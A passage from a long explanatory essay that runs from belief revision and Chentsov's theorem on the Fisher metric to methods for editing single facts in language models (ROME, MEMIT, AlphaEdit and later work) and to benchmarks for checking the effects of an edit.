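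The same thing can happen with a less contrived vocabulary. Dalal suggests using his rule to find faults in a device. Suppose a fault in component b would explain the device's behavior, and so would faults in c, d and e together. The rule selects only the first explanation. But if c, d and e are on one circuit board, and the technician's list has the board as a single item, then each explanation involves one faulty item, and the rule keeps both.

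*Minimal change in modal logic S5* still describes Dalal's rule as the most prominent distance-based revision operation. With this rule, nobody has to supply an ordering of worlds for each belief set. *Revision Operators With Compact Representations* generalises the rule by letting the user rank the atoms, so that she could, for example, give up a belief about the wind before one about the rain. One ranking of three atoms provides orderings for all 256 belief sets that the language allows. The user still has to decide what the atoms are, and this leaves her a lot of freedom, because with enough extra atoms in the language, Dalal's original rule can reproduce any AGM revision.

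Without further information, a rule can pass the test only if it discards nearly all of the believer's earlier beliefs. Any way of giving the eight worlds eight different combinations of truth values is a possible vocabulary, and some of these vocabularies swap two of the cold worlds while leaving everything else in place. A rule that gives the same result in all of them therefore cannot prefer one cold world to another. It has to keep all four, so the believer retains only "not hot". Rott's comparison of belief sets by inclusion also does not depend on the atoms, but it never ranks one candidate above another. A believer who starts with an ordering of the worlds can do better, because the ordering does not change with how she describes them, but someone has to supply it.

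### Are some vocabularies better than others?

The weather example comes from a debate about closeness to the truth. Karl Popper had tried to define how one false theory could be nearer to the truth than another, and in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently showed that his definition failed. Tichý proposed counting the weather conditions a theory gets wrong, and Miller objected that the count changes in the Minnesotan vocabulary. If it is hot, rainy and windy, the theory "not hot, rainy, windy" contains one mistake in the original vocabulary and three in the Minnesotan one. The calculation for beliefs is the same, with the believer's present opinion in place of the truth.

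Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary, even though "Minnesotan" can seem like an artificial compound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) points out that the definitions work equally well in reverse. For a speaker of the second language, "rainy" is the compound, meaning "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

Some philosophers therefore appeal to facts about the world to choose between descriptions. David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, and "rainy" presumably marks a more natural division than "Minnesotan" does. If so, counting flips of natural properties would be a privileged measure. But it is hard to know which properties are natural. David Armstrong left that question to developed science, whose basic terms are more likely to be "electron" and "mass" than "hot" and "rainy". Lewis allowed naturalness to come in degrees,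 so that a property is more natural if it has a shorter definition in the basic terms, but nobody can write out such a definition of rain. The encyclopedia adds that if we do not know which properties count, we cannot even estimate how close a theory is. For example, someone who learns only that it is rainy has a reason to prefer theories that predict rain if "rainy" is natural, but not if "Minnesotan" is natural instead.

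Nelson Goodman's answer to a similar puzzle relies on weaker assumptions. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things that are green if first examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date has been both green and grue, so the evidence alone does not favor the prediction that later ones will be green. Goodman preferred "green" because people have often used it in successful predictions. He called such predicates entrenched, which is different from the entrenchment of a belief. By this standard, "rainy" is far more entrenched than "Minnesotan". But a community that had always talked about Minnesotan weather could make the same argument for its own word, so entrenchment by use cannot make any measure of change privileged. It is still a sensible way to choose a vocabulary, though it gives no guidance about new terms.

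Tichý and his defenders deny that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. In the first vocabulary, "hot, rainy, windy" and "not hot, rainy, windy" are neighbors because they differ in one condition, but their supposed translations into the second differ in all three. If a possibility's identity depends partly on which possibilities are its neighbors, at least one of the translations is wrong. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, compares Miller's demand to insisting that a distance be the same number in yards as in meters.

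The comparison is not very convincing. Converting meters to yards changes the numbers but never changes which of two objects is nearer, whereas Miller's redescription changes which of two theories is closer to the truth. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated*, answers that he only meant to show that one has to state the units. He also has a better argument. If "Minnesotan" is defined from "hot" and "rainy", one should translate it back before counting, and then no distance changes. If it is a basic concept, nothing guarantees that the translations are correct.

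This is consistent, but it gives up the search for a privileged measure. Raclavský accepts this, writing that there is no absolute conceptual system. According to the encyclopedia, it may also make theories hard to compare. Physicists can build classical mechanics on mass and position or on mass and momentum, for example, and they normally regard the two versions as equivalent. In the weather example, there is also the difficulty that two people who hear the same news and follow the same rule may disagree about whether to take an umbrella, even though they could check who was right by looking out of the window.

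In practice it helps to ask how the believer got her beliefs. Suppose she read a thermometer, a rain gauge and a wind meter, and then learned that the thermometer was wrong. She has no reason to doubt the other two instruments, so she should still believe that it is rainy and windy. Suppose another person read only the thermometer, and inferred the rest from a report that at this time of year it is rainy and windy exactly when it is hot. When she learns that the thermometer was wrong, she should conclude that it is dry and still, which is the smallest change in the Minnesotan vocabulary. Both people began with the same belief set, which doesn't show how they got their beliefs. The better vocabulary for each person is the one whose atoms match her separate pieces of evidence.

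### Fitting the measure to the answer

Lewis faced the problem of choosing a measure on a larger scale in his theory of counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979), such a statement is true if some world where both its "if" part and its "then" part are true is more similar to ours than any world where the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. So to evaluate the statement, one changes the world as little as possible to make the "if" part true.

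Kit Fine objected with an example about Richard Nixon. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and the signal fails looks much more like ours than a world in ruins, so the statement is false on the obvious measure of similarity.

Lewis replied by comparing several worlds in which Nixon presses the button. He assumed that the actual world has deterministic laws, that Nixon never pressed the button, and that the launch system was fully automatic and working. A violation of law here means an event that breaks the laws of the actual world.

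| World | What happens | Match with actual events | Violations of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and war follows | Perfect until just before he presses it | One small |
| 2 | The laws hold throughout, so the past must have been different too | Never perfect | None |
| 3 | As in world 1, but the signal dies in the wire; his fingerprints and memories remain | Perfect before, approximate afterwards | Two small |
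| 4 | As in world 3, but every trace of the act disappears as well | Perfect before, and perfect again soon afterwards | One small, one enormous |

Fine's statement is true only if world 1 is the most similar. Lewis therefore adopted these priorities, in descending order of importance:

1. Avoid large and widespread violations of law.
2. Make the region of perfect match as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small violations of law.
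4. Give little or no weight to approximate match, even in matters that concern people greatly.

Under the last rule, whether civilisation survives hardly affects how similar two worlds are. Few people would judge similarity this way, and Lewis did not expect them to. He argued that we should use the counterfactuals we already accept to find the right measure of similarity, rather than the reverse. He also thought that different conversations call for different measures, and that some similarities count for nothing. For example, nobody judges how similar Wittgenstein's writings are to Heidegger's by comparing their ratios of vowels to consonants.

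A measure fitted to a set of judgments cannot justify them, but it can still fail on new ones. Tichý described a man who always wears his hat in bad weather and decides at random whether to wear it in good weather. The weather is bad and he is wearing it. It doesn't seem true that he would be wearing it if the weather had been good, so the fact that he is actually wearing it should carry no weight. Sidney Morgenbesser's case points the other way. Someone declines to bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. Most people would say that she would have won if she had bet, which keeps the result of the toss fixed. Lewis admitted that he did not know why such cases lead to different judgments.

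Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that Lewis's priorities fail in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes, such as frying an egg. One small violation of law is enough to join a future exactly like ours to a past in which nobody cracked the egg. The priorities then give no reason to keep our past rather than our future, although everyone assumes that the past would have been the same.

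### Chentsov's theorem

The best argument for privileging one measure of change comes from probability. In 1972 the mathematician Nikolai Chentsov asked which measures of a small change in probabilities stay the same under a particular kind of redescription.

Suppose a forecaster lists two outcomes, rain and no rain. She could also toss a fair coin each day and list "rain and heads" and "rain and tails" separately. The longer list contains no more information about the weather, so a change in the chance of rain should be equally large on either list. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to telling the candidate distributions apart. Given the summary, the remaining details have the same probabilities under every candidate. Whether it rained is a sufficient statistic here, because heads is equally likely whatever the chance of rain is.

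The Fisher metric passes this test. If a small change adds δᵢ to the probability pᵢ of outcome i, its squared length is

Σ δᵢ² / pᵢ

Splitting an outcome into equal halves turns δ²/p into two terms of (δ/2)²/(p/2), which add up to δ²/p again. Squared distance does not divide by p, so it fails the test, which is why Judy's answer changed when she divided Blue territory in two.

Chentsov proved that the Fisher metric is the only one that passes, apart from a constant factor that works like a choice of units. Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, concludes that it is in effect the only natural metric on a family of probability distributions. For finitely many outcomes, the argument goes roughly as follows:

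1. If N outcomes are equally likely, nothing distinguishes one from another, so the squared length of a small change must be a constant times Σ δᵢ².
2. Other distributions come from grouping equally likely outcomes. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, for example, correspond to six lottery tickets in groups of three, two and one.
3. A change of δ in a group of k tickets adds δ/k to each. The group therefore contributes k · (δ/k)², or δ²/k. Since k = N · p, this is δ²/p divided by N.
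4. Splitting every ticket further must not alter the result, which forces the constant factor to be the same for every N.

A continuity argument then extends the result to probabilities that are not fractions. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) gives a related result, that the Fisher metric is also the only one under which adding noise to the data never makes two distributions easier to tell apart.

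This uniqueness holds only among Riemannian metrics, which are measures whose square is a quadratic function of a small change. The sum of absolute differences is also unchanged when outcomes are split, but it is not a Riemannian metric. Dowty adds that the extensions of the theorem to infinitely many outcomes do not rule out another natural metric for an individual family of distributions. He rules this out for exponential families, a large class that includes the bell curves, if the metric must also behave consistently when someone repeats an observation independently.

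Miller's vocabulary does not change the Fisher metric, because it renames the same eight outcomes. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.90 to hot, rainy and windy weather, 0.08 to cold, rainy and windy weather, and 0.02 to cold, dry and still weather. If she learns that it is not hot, conditioning makes rain and wind 80% likely in either vocabulary. The result now depends on her old probabilities rather than on the choice of atoms. If she had given every cold world a probability of zero, she could not condition on learning that it is not hot.

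### Ordinary and natural gradients

The Fisher metric has a practical use in training models. A model's loss is a score for how badly it does, and the gradient of the loss, ∇L, shows how quickly the loss changes as each parameter, or weight, changes. Gradient descent takes small steps that reduce the loss as much as possible for a given size of step, so it needs a measure of size. The ordinary method uses squared distance between parameters. The natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari proposed, uses the Fisher metric and so, as *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) explains, measures the change in the model's probability distribution directly. With η for the step size and F for the matrix that expresses the Fisher metric in the chosen parameters, the steps are

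ordinary: new parameters = old parameters − η · ∇L

natural: new parameters = old parameters − η · F⁻¹ · ∇L

Suppose a model gives coin A a 10% chance of heads and coin B a 50% chance. In the data, A lands heads 20% of the time and B 60%, and the loss is the average negative log of the probability the model gave to each outcome. The programmer can store each chance of heads as a probability p or as its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and both formats can express the same predictions.

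| Method | Format | How far A's probability moves for each 1 that B's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | Probabilities | 2.78 |
| Ordinary gradient | Log-odds | 0.36 |
| Natural gradient | Either | 1.00 |

With ordinary gradients, the storage format determines which prediction changes more. The natural gradient removes this effect only for very small steps. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) stresses that finite steps generally lead to different distributions under different parameters. With η = 0.01, coin A's probability rises to 0.101 in both formats. With η = 1, it rises to 0.200 if the model stores probabilities and to 0.252 if it stores log-odds. According to *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), the discrepancy disappears if one set of parameters is a linear rescaling of the other, as with Celsius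 and Fahrenheit.

Chentsov's theorem cannot determine which measure to use for larger changes, for a similar reason. For tiny changes, KL(new‖old), KL(old‖new) and the other smooth f-divergences are all proportional to the squared Fisher length, so the choice among them hardly matters. When the doctor's estimate of a patient's risk goes from 20% to 19%, the two KL divergences are 0.000317 and 0.000321. When it goes from 20% to 5%, KL(old‖new) is about 50% larger than KL(new‖old). Both respect sufficient statistics at any size of change, so Chentsov's requirement gives no reason to prefer either.

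One could measure a large change by the Fisher length of the shortest path between the two distributions. This would put Judy's probability of Blue at 0.517, as the Hellinger distance does. It would also make 40% a smaller change than 5% for the doctor, which agrees with KL(old‖new), while KL(new‖old) ranks them the other way. Shortest paths are a natural choice in geometry, but a believer who changes her mind does not pass through the distributions in between, and the theorem gives no reason to measure her change as if she did.

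The theorem also doesn't determine which distribution to measure. Many models have a separate distribution for each situation, and someone has to decide how much each situation counts. *An Extended Čencov-Campbell Characterization of Conditional Information Geometry* (2012) extends the uniqueness result to such models. Even so, *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014) concludes that the choice of metric depends on the problem and on whether there is a known and natural distribution over the situations. In its simple example, a weighted metric led to the fastest learning, but only with the best weights. One way of editing language models involves a similar choice, because it weights changes by how common the inputs are.

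Suppose a forecasting program gives a 50% chance of rain in both winter and summer, and a programmer can correct an error by raising either the winter figure to 60% or the summer figure to 65%. The winter correction is the smaller change if people consult the program equally often in both seasons, but the summer correction is smaller if nine in ten consultations happen in winter.

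## Editing one fact in a language model

The forecasting program stored its winter and summer figures separately, so the programmer could correct one without changing the other. A language model has no separate entry for each fact. The same weights contribute to many answers, so changing them to correct one answer may change others. Retraining the whole model would take far too much computation for a single correction. Researchers have therefore developed locate-then-edit methods, which find a small part of the model that matters for the fact and then solve for the smallest change to that part that corrects the answer.

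### Locating the fact

Most of these methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). An edit changes only the object, for example from "Seattle" to "Paris".

The models in question are transformers. A transformer represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that each add something to them. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier words to later ones, and a feed-forward network processes each position on its own. To find out which of these parts matter for a fact, Meng and colleagues ran the model on the same sentence three times:

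1. They ran it normally and recorded every intermediate vector.
2. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which makes the model likely to lose the right answer.
3. They repeated the noisy run but put one recorded vector back, to see how much of the right answer's probability returned.

They did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring the output of a feed-forward network recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. ROME therefore edits a feed-forward network in one of the middle layers.

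### Keys, values and the measure C

The feed-forward network turns its input into a vector k and then multiplies k by a matrix of weights, W. ROME treats W as a store in which k is a key and Wk is the value that the key retrieves. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the key for the subject. The editor places "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averages the vectors k at the last piece of the name.
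2. Find a value that produces the new answer. The editor searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the network's output at that position. The search also keeps KL(new‖old) small for the words that follow "Space Needle is a", so that the Needle does not turn into something else altogether.
3. Change W so that the key retrieves the new value.

Many matrices satisfy the last step, so the editor needs a measure of change. If Δ is the change to W, the value for any existing key k moves by Δk. ROME minimises the sum of the squared movements over all existing keys:

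Σ ‖Δk‖² = trace(Δ C Δᵀ), where C = KKᵀ

The columns of K are the existing keys. Nobody has a complete list of them, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. Writing k\* for the subject's key and v\* for the new value, the solution is

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C penalises changes to W more heavily in directions where existing keys are long or numerous. If C is replaced with the identity matrix, the formula minimises the sum of the squared changes to the weights, which is the squared Euclidean distance between the old and new W.

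A store with two weights shows the difference. Suppose it holds ten keys, nine of them (1, 0) and one (0, 1), and returns 0 for all of them because both weights are zero. Then C is a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1. The editor wants the new key (1, 1) to return 1, so the two weights must add to 1. The last column of the table shows what happens if she keeps the output for the common key (1, 0) at 0.

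| | Plain distance | Measured with C | Common key fully protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0, 1) |
| Edited key (1, 1) returns | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common key (1, 0) returns | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rare key (0, 1) returns | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Paraphrase key (1.4, 0.6) returns | 1 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| Paraphrase key (1.4, 1) returns | 1.2 | 1.04 | 1 |

Minimizing plain distance gives squared weight changes that total 0.5 and squared disturbances of the ten old keys that total 2.5. With C, these totals are 0.82 and 0.9. So each solution is the smallest change by its own measure but not by the other.

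One clear advantage of C is that it passes the redescription test for changes of scale. Multiplying the first coordinate of every key by three and dividing the first weight by three would not alter any output. But the edit that minimizes plain distance would then disturb the common key's output by 0.9 instead of 0.5, while the edit that uses C would still disturb it by 0.1. C does depend on the sample of text, so an editor who sampled legal contracts instead of Wikipedia would protect different directions.

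### Editing many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. They no longer require each new key to retrieve its value exactly. Instead they minimise the total squared error over old and new keys together, which gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the new keys, and R contains the differences between the values they should retrieve and the values they retrieve now. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over the sampled text, multiplied by λ, which is typically about 15,000. In effect, λ is the assumed number of old keys in the layer.

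This means the editor weighs the success condition against preserving the old keys. In the store with two weights, λ is 10 and the new weights are about (0.05, 0.47). The edited key then returns only 0.53, because the editor accepts about half the intended change to limit the effect on the ten old keys. If she sets λ to 1, it returns 0.92.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in the model GPT-J. Each layer supplies an equal share of what is still missing. If the whole change has size 1, making it in one layer gives a squared size of 1, while splitting it equally among six gives a total of 6 × (1/6)², or 1/6. Minimizing squared size therefore always favors spreading a change over more layers, whereas minimizing the number of altered layers would confine it to one.

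### Protecting old keys absolutely

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AlphaEdit* that the trade goes wrong in practice, because editors give too much weight to the new facts and too little to the old ones. The damage builds up over successive edits and shifts the model's internal vectors away from their original distribution. Their method, AlphaEdit, takes the old keys out of the trade:

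1. It collects the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀.
2. It finds the directions in which these keys have almost no length, namely the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues of at most 0.01.
3. It removes from every edit whatever lies outside those directions, by multiplying the change by a projection matrix P.

The protected keys then retrieve what they retrieved before, since ΔPK₀ is zero, or nearly zero given the cutoff. This is the last column of the table. The editor computes P once and can reuse it for any later edit. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight model LLaMA3, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit also protected unrelated facts better, so together these results are a strong argument for projection.

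The guarantee covers only the sampled keys and only the matrix that the editor changes. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of the original results but found that performance declined after about 5,000 edits and that AlphaEdit's advantage was inconsistent on newer models.

One possible reason is that P stays fixed while the number of facts to protect grows. AlphaEdit protects earlier edits only with a penalty, and Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) show in *EvoEdit* that this penalty becomes increasingly restrictive as edits accumulate. Their method removes the direction of each edited key from P before the next edit. They prove that, without a cutoff, P then blocks exactly the directions spanned by the original keys and all the edited ones. They report stable results for up to 10,000 edits.

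Full protection limits the number of possible edits, however. In the store with two weights, protecting (1, 0) leaves one free direction, and the edit to (1, 1) uses it, so no second edit is possible. Real models have thousands of directions and take much longer to run out, but each edit with an independent key uses one more unless the length of the key's unprotected part falls below the cutoff.

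### The covariance trap

People rarely ask about a fact in the words an editor used to insert it. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) studied edits of several facts about the same subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. These edits share a key because a transformer processes text from left to right, so its computation at the last token of the company's name cannot depend on the relation mentioned later. One value must therefore encode all the new facts. An existing variant of MEMIT finds such a value, and the edited model completes the original sentences correctly, but it often fails when a user asks for the same facts in a question or an instruction.

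Liu and colleagues explain the failure by comparing two quantities. The tolerance is how much random noise one can add to the new value before the model stops giving the right answer reliably. The shift is how far the retrieved value moves when the same fact comes in another wording. The model should fail when the shift exceeds the tolerance. They measured both in two models, using 200 samples in the main experiment:

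| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, one fact per subject | 92.9 | 10.2 |
| Tolerance, several facts per subject | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| Shift, measured with C | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| Shift, with the identity matrix instead | 17.4 | 2.2 |

Tolerance falls sharply when one value has to serve several facts. With C, the shift then exceeds the tolerance in both models, which is the covariance trap. Replacing C with the identity matrix brings the shift below the tolerance in Qwen but not in Llama. RoSE, the paper's own method, therefore also uses eight wordings of each fact when searching for the value, which raises the tolerance. A single edit per subject avoids the trap because its tolerance is so large. The paper does not consider this an advantage, since the large tolerance seems to reflect a model that produces the new content whenever the subject comes up.

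The table for the store with two weights shows how the trap works. The paraphrase (1.4, 0.6) has less of the rare second coordinate than the edited key. With C, nearly all of the edit depends on that coordinate, so the result drops to 0.68. The other paraphrase, (1.4, 1), differs from the edited key only in the common coordinate, and C does better on it than plain distance. If rewording moved keys in the same proportions as ordinary text varies, C would give the smallest average squared shift of any measure, because that is what it minimises. The trap exists only if rewording moves keys relatively more in the rare directions.

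Liu and colleagues assume that it does, treating the effect of rewording as noise that is equally strong in all directions. Their derivation is not convincing, because it assumes that KᵀC⁻¹δ is about zero, which would make the shift about zero too. Here δ is the change in the key, and K now holds the edited keys. The measurements are better evidence, and they show a larger shift with C in both models.

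They criticize projection for the same reason. AlphaEdit builds P from the same statistics as C, and P passes any part of the rewording that lies in the permitted directions at full strength. In the example, the first paraphrase returns only 0.6 under full protection. They mention AlphaEdit rather than EvoEdit, but EvoEdit uses the same kind of matrix, and they suspect that methods that repeatedly update such a matrix may accumulate distortion.

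They also consider such protection unnecessary because the keys of different subjects are nearly perpendicular. In Qwen, the keys' average cosine similarity was 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means pointing in the same direction. An edit to one subject should then barely affect another, even under plain distance. RoSE did preserve unrelated answers about as well as the methods that use C. Subjects with similar names are an exception. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" have a similarity of about 0.5, and an edit saying that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16 also changed the answer for the iPhone 11. The variant of MEMIT that uses C made the same mistake.

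A similarity of 0.04 has little effect in one edit, but the effect may add up over thousands. If keys are about equally long, each edit made under plain distance moves the value for an unrelated subject by about 4% of the size of the edit. If 2,000 edits push in random directions, the total shift is about 0.04 × √2,000, or 1.8 times the size of one edit. Liu and colleagues tested at most 40 consecutive edits, and RoSE's overall score on Llama fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. Plain distance is probably better for editing a few facts that people will ask about in many ways, and projection is probably better for a long series of corrections.

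### Weights, activations or outputs

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all measure change in the hidden activations that one layer outputs. One could also measure it in the weights or in the probabilities the model assigns to words.

Plain distance between weights is the simplest of these measures, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that two changes of equal size by this measure can do very different amounts of harm. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple mappings, each turning one input direction into one output direction with a certain strength. The researchers sorted the mappings in LLaMA3's feed-forward matrices into ten groups by strength and added random changes of the same total size to the input directions of each group. Changes to the strongest groups sharply reduced the model's performance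 on general language tasks, while changes to the weakest three groups had little or no effect. Their method, REVIVE, removes the components of any edit that involve the strongest directions.

Activations are closer to the output a user sees, but the size of a change in activations may not match its effect on that output. The measure Σ‖Δk‖² counts shifts in every direction of the retrieved value equally, although later layers may amplify a shift in one direction and be unaffected by a shift in another.

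In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) measure change in the output probabilities. They edit by fine-tuning a single matrix, which normally means raising the probability of the new answer as far as possible, no matter which other words lose probability. KLOD differs from this in three ways:

- It stops pushing once the new answer reaches a chosen probability, usually 0.85.
- It sets the new answer aside, rescales the probabilities of all other words to add up to 1, and keeps KL(old‖new) between the results small.
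- At the positions before the answer, it keeps KL(old‖new) small for all words.

Suppose a model completes the sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle" at 0.90, "Tacoma" at 0.06, "Portland" at 0.03 and "Paris" at 0.01. If the edit meets its goals exactly, "Paris" rises to 0.85 and the others fall to 0.136, 0.009 and 0.005, in the same proportions as before. This is Jeffrey's rule applied to two groups, "Paris" and all other words. Keeping the old proportions is doubtful here, since the usual reason for such an edit is that "Seattle" in particular is wrong.

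Jeong and colleagues compared KLOD with a similar fine-tuning method that lacks these restrictions. After 3,000 edits to Llama 3, KLOD preserved 44.75% of the model's answers to unrelated prompts, while the other method preserved 1.87%. But when prompts for the edited facts were reworded, KLOD got 47.37% correct and the other method got 55.83%. This resembles the tradeoff in the covariance trap, where better protection for other facts makes the edit more fragile. On Qwen2.5, KLOD did better on both measures, so the tradeoff is not inevitable.

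They also measured how much the edits changed the Llama model's predictions on unrelated prompts. The KL divergence at the answer position was 1.1 for KLOD, 4.8 for AlphaEdit and 13.9 for ROME. This test favours KLOD, which minimises the same kind of divergence, though only on the prompts used for editing.

Output measures have a practical drawback, which is that the editor must keep running the model to find out how large a change is. *CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026) approximate the effect on outputs by a formula in the weights. Near the original model, the harm done by a small change depends on the curvature λᵢ in each direction, meaning how steeply the harm grows as the weights move that way. If αᵢ is the distance moved in direction i and ε is the permitted harm, the limit is

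Σ λᵢαᵢ² ≤ 2ε

A limit on plain distance would bound Σ αᵢ² instead. If two directions have curvatures of 9 and 1, an editor can move three times as far in the second as in the first for the same harm. C plays the same role for the output of a single layer. If the harm is a KL divergence between output distributions, the curvatures come from the Fisher metric.

### Edits that arrive one after another

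Editors usually learn of errors one at a time, and making the smallest change for each error may not produce the smallest change overall. Suppose that after the first edit in the store with two weights, the editor learns that the key (0, 1) must return 0. The smallest change, measured with C, takes the weights from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.1, 0). The key (1, 1) now returns 0.1, so the first edit is almost undone. If she had solved for both facts together, she would have found (1, 0), which satisfies both, though the common key then returns 1.

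The same problem came up with successive statements about probabilities, and the remedy there was to remember all of them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind RoSE, prove in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that an editor can do the equivalent without solving the whole problem again. Their rule for the next edit is

Δⱼ₊₁ = Δⱼ + λ₁(rⱼ₊₁ − Δⱼkⱼ₊₁)kⱼ₊₁ᵀAⱼ₊₁⁻¹

Here Δⱼ is the total change after j edits, and r is the difference between the desired value and the one the original model retrieves. Subtracting Δⱼkⱼ₊₁ removes what earlier edits contribute for this key. The matrix A adds up the keys of the original facts and of all edits so far, with weight λ₂ on the original facts and λ₁ on the edits. After every step, the weights are exactly those that MEMIT would produce from all the edits at once. The baseline is always the original model, not the latest edited one.

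Liu and colleagues also prove upper limits on how large the weights can become, provided that the keys and differences stay bounded and the keys cover every direction. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, and with the logarithm of that number if the editor protects earlier keys but omits the correction Δⱼkⱼ₊₁. Under their rule the limit is constant, but the weights can still change within it. In the first edited layer of Qwen3-8B, the weights' overall size rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000.

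They call the result optimal, but it is optimal only for the objective the editor has chosen, here λ₁ times the error on new facts plus λ₂ times the error on old ones. If λ₁ grows without limit, the solution becomes ROME's, and if λ₂ does, it becomes essentially AlphaEdit's. They also derive a separate rule for AlphaEdit that fits its own objective just as well, so the theorem gives no basis for choosing between the two.

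The equivalence also requires that the editor change only one layer, or several with independent objectives. MEMIT's usual procedure does not meet this condition, because a change to one layer alters the keys in the next. Rounding errors can also make the results differ. After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, the fastest way of computing the rule left 81.2% of the edits successful, compared with 91.3% for making all the edits at once. Slower calculations reduced this gap, and one of them eliminated it.

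## Checking what an edit changed

An editing method can reach its objective exactly and still damage the model, because the objective covers only the listed facts and a sample of text. The editor therefore needs separate tests. Suppose she has changed a model's answer about the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. She would run these checks:

| Check | Example | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | "The Space Needle is in the city of" | "Paris" |
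| Paraphrases | "Which city should I visit to see the Space Needle?" | "Paris" |
| Unrelated facts | "Pike Place Market is in the city of" | Still "Seattle" |
| Downstream facts | "Which country is the Space Needle in?" | "France" |
| General ability | Exams, mathematics, coding | As good as before |
| All of these after many edits | The same prompts after 1,000 edits | The same results |

Researchers call the first three scores reliability (or efficacy), generality and locality (or specificity). *SCAN* (2026) bases all three on the edited model's answers. Reliability and generality are the shares of prompts that get the new answer, and locality is the share of unrelated prompts that get the same answer as before. Many papers use a weaker test of the edited prompt, which only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. If an edit is meant to replace "Seattle" with "Paris",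 a model that gives "Paris" 2% and "Seattle" 1% passes this test even if it gives "Tacoma" 60%.

Checking whether an edit changed a model's general ability requires broader tests. MMLU is an exam on many subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

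### Facts that should change too

The Space Needle's country depends on its city, so "change nothing else" is the wrong instruction for this edit. Moving the tower to Paris should also change its country to France. A model that still places it in the United States has changed one answer instead of two, just as correcting only the date of the design review changed one calendar entry instead of three. Parikh's relevance requirement would not protect the old country, since it covers only beliefs that are separate from the edited one. A locality test that included the country would wrongly count "France" as damage.

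The tester therefore has to sort the surrounding facts into those that should change and those that should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a rate for each group. The positive ripple rate is the share of facts in the first group for which the edited model gives the correct new answer. The negative ripple rate is the share of facts in the second group that the original model got right and the edited model gets wrong.

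They use RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits that Cohen and colleagues built for this purpose. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists its six criteria. Four of them concern what should follow from an edit:

- logical generalization (if Ann becomes Ben's sibling, Ben becomes Ann's);
- compositionality I, which combines the new fact with another fact about its object;
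- compositionality II, which reaches the new fact through another subject;
- subject aliasing, which uses another name for the subject.

The other two are preservation (Ann's other siblings remain her siblings) and relation specificity (her birthplace stays the same).

### An invented world with exact answers

For most real edits, nobody knows exactly how far the other answers should move. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, avoided this difficulty by training a model on an invented world:

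1. They took subjects and ten relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and made some relations depend on others. For example, a person's occupation depended on where they had studied.
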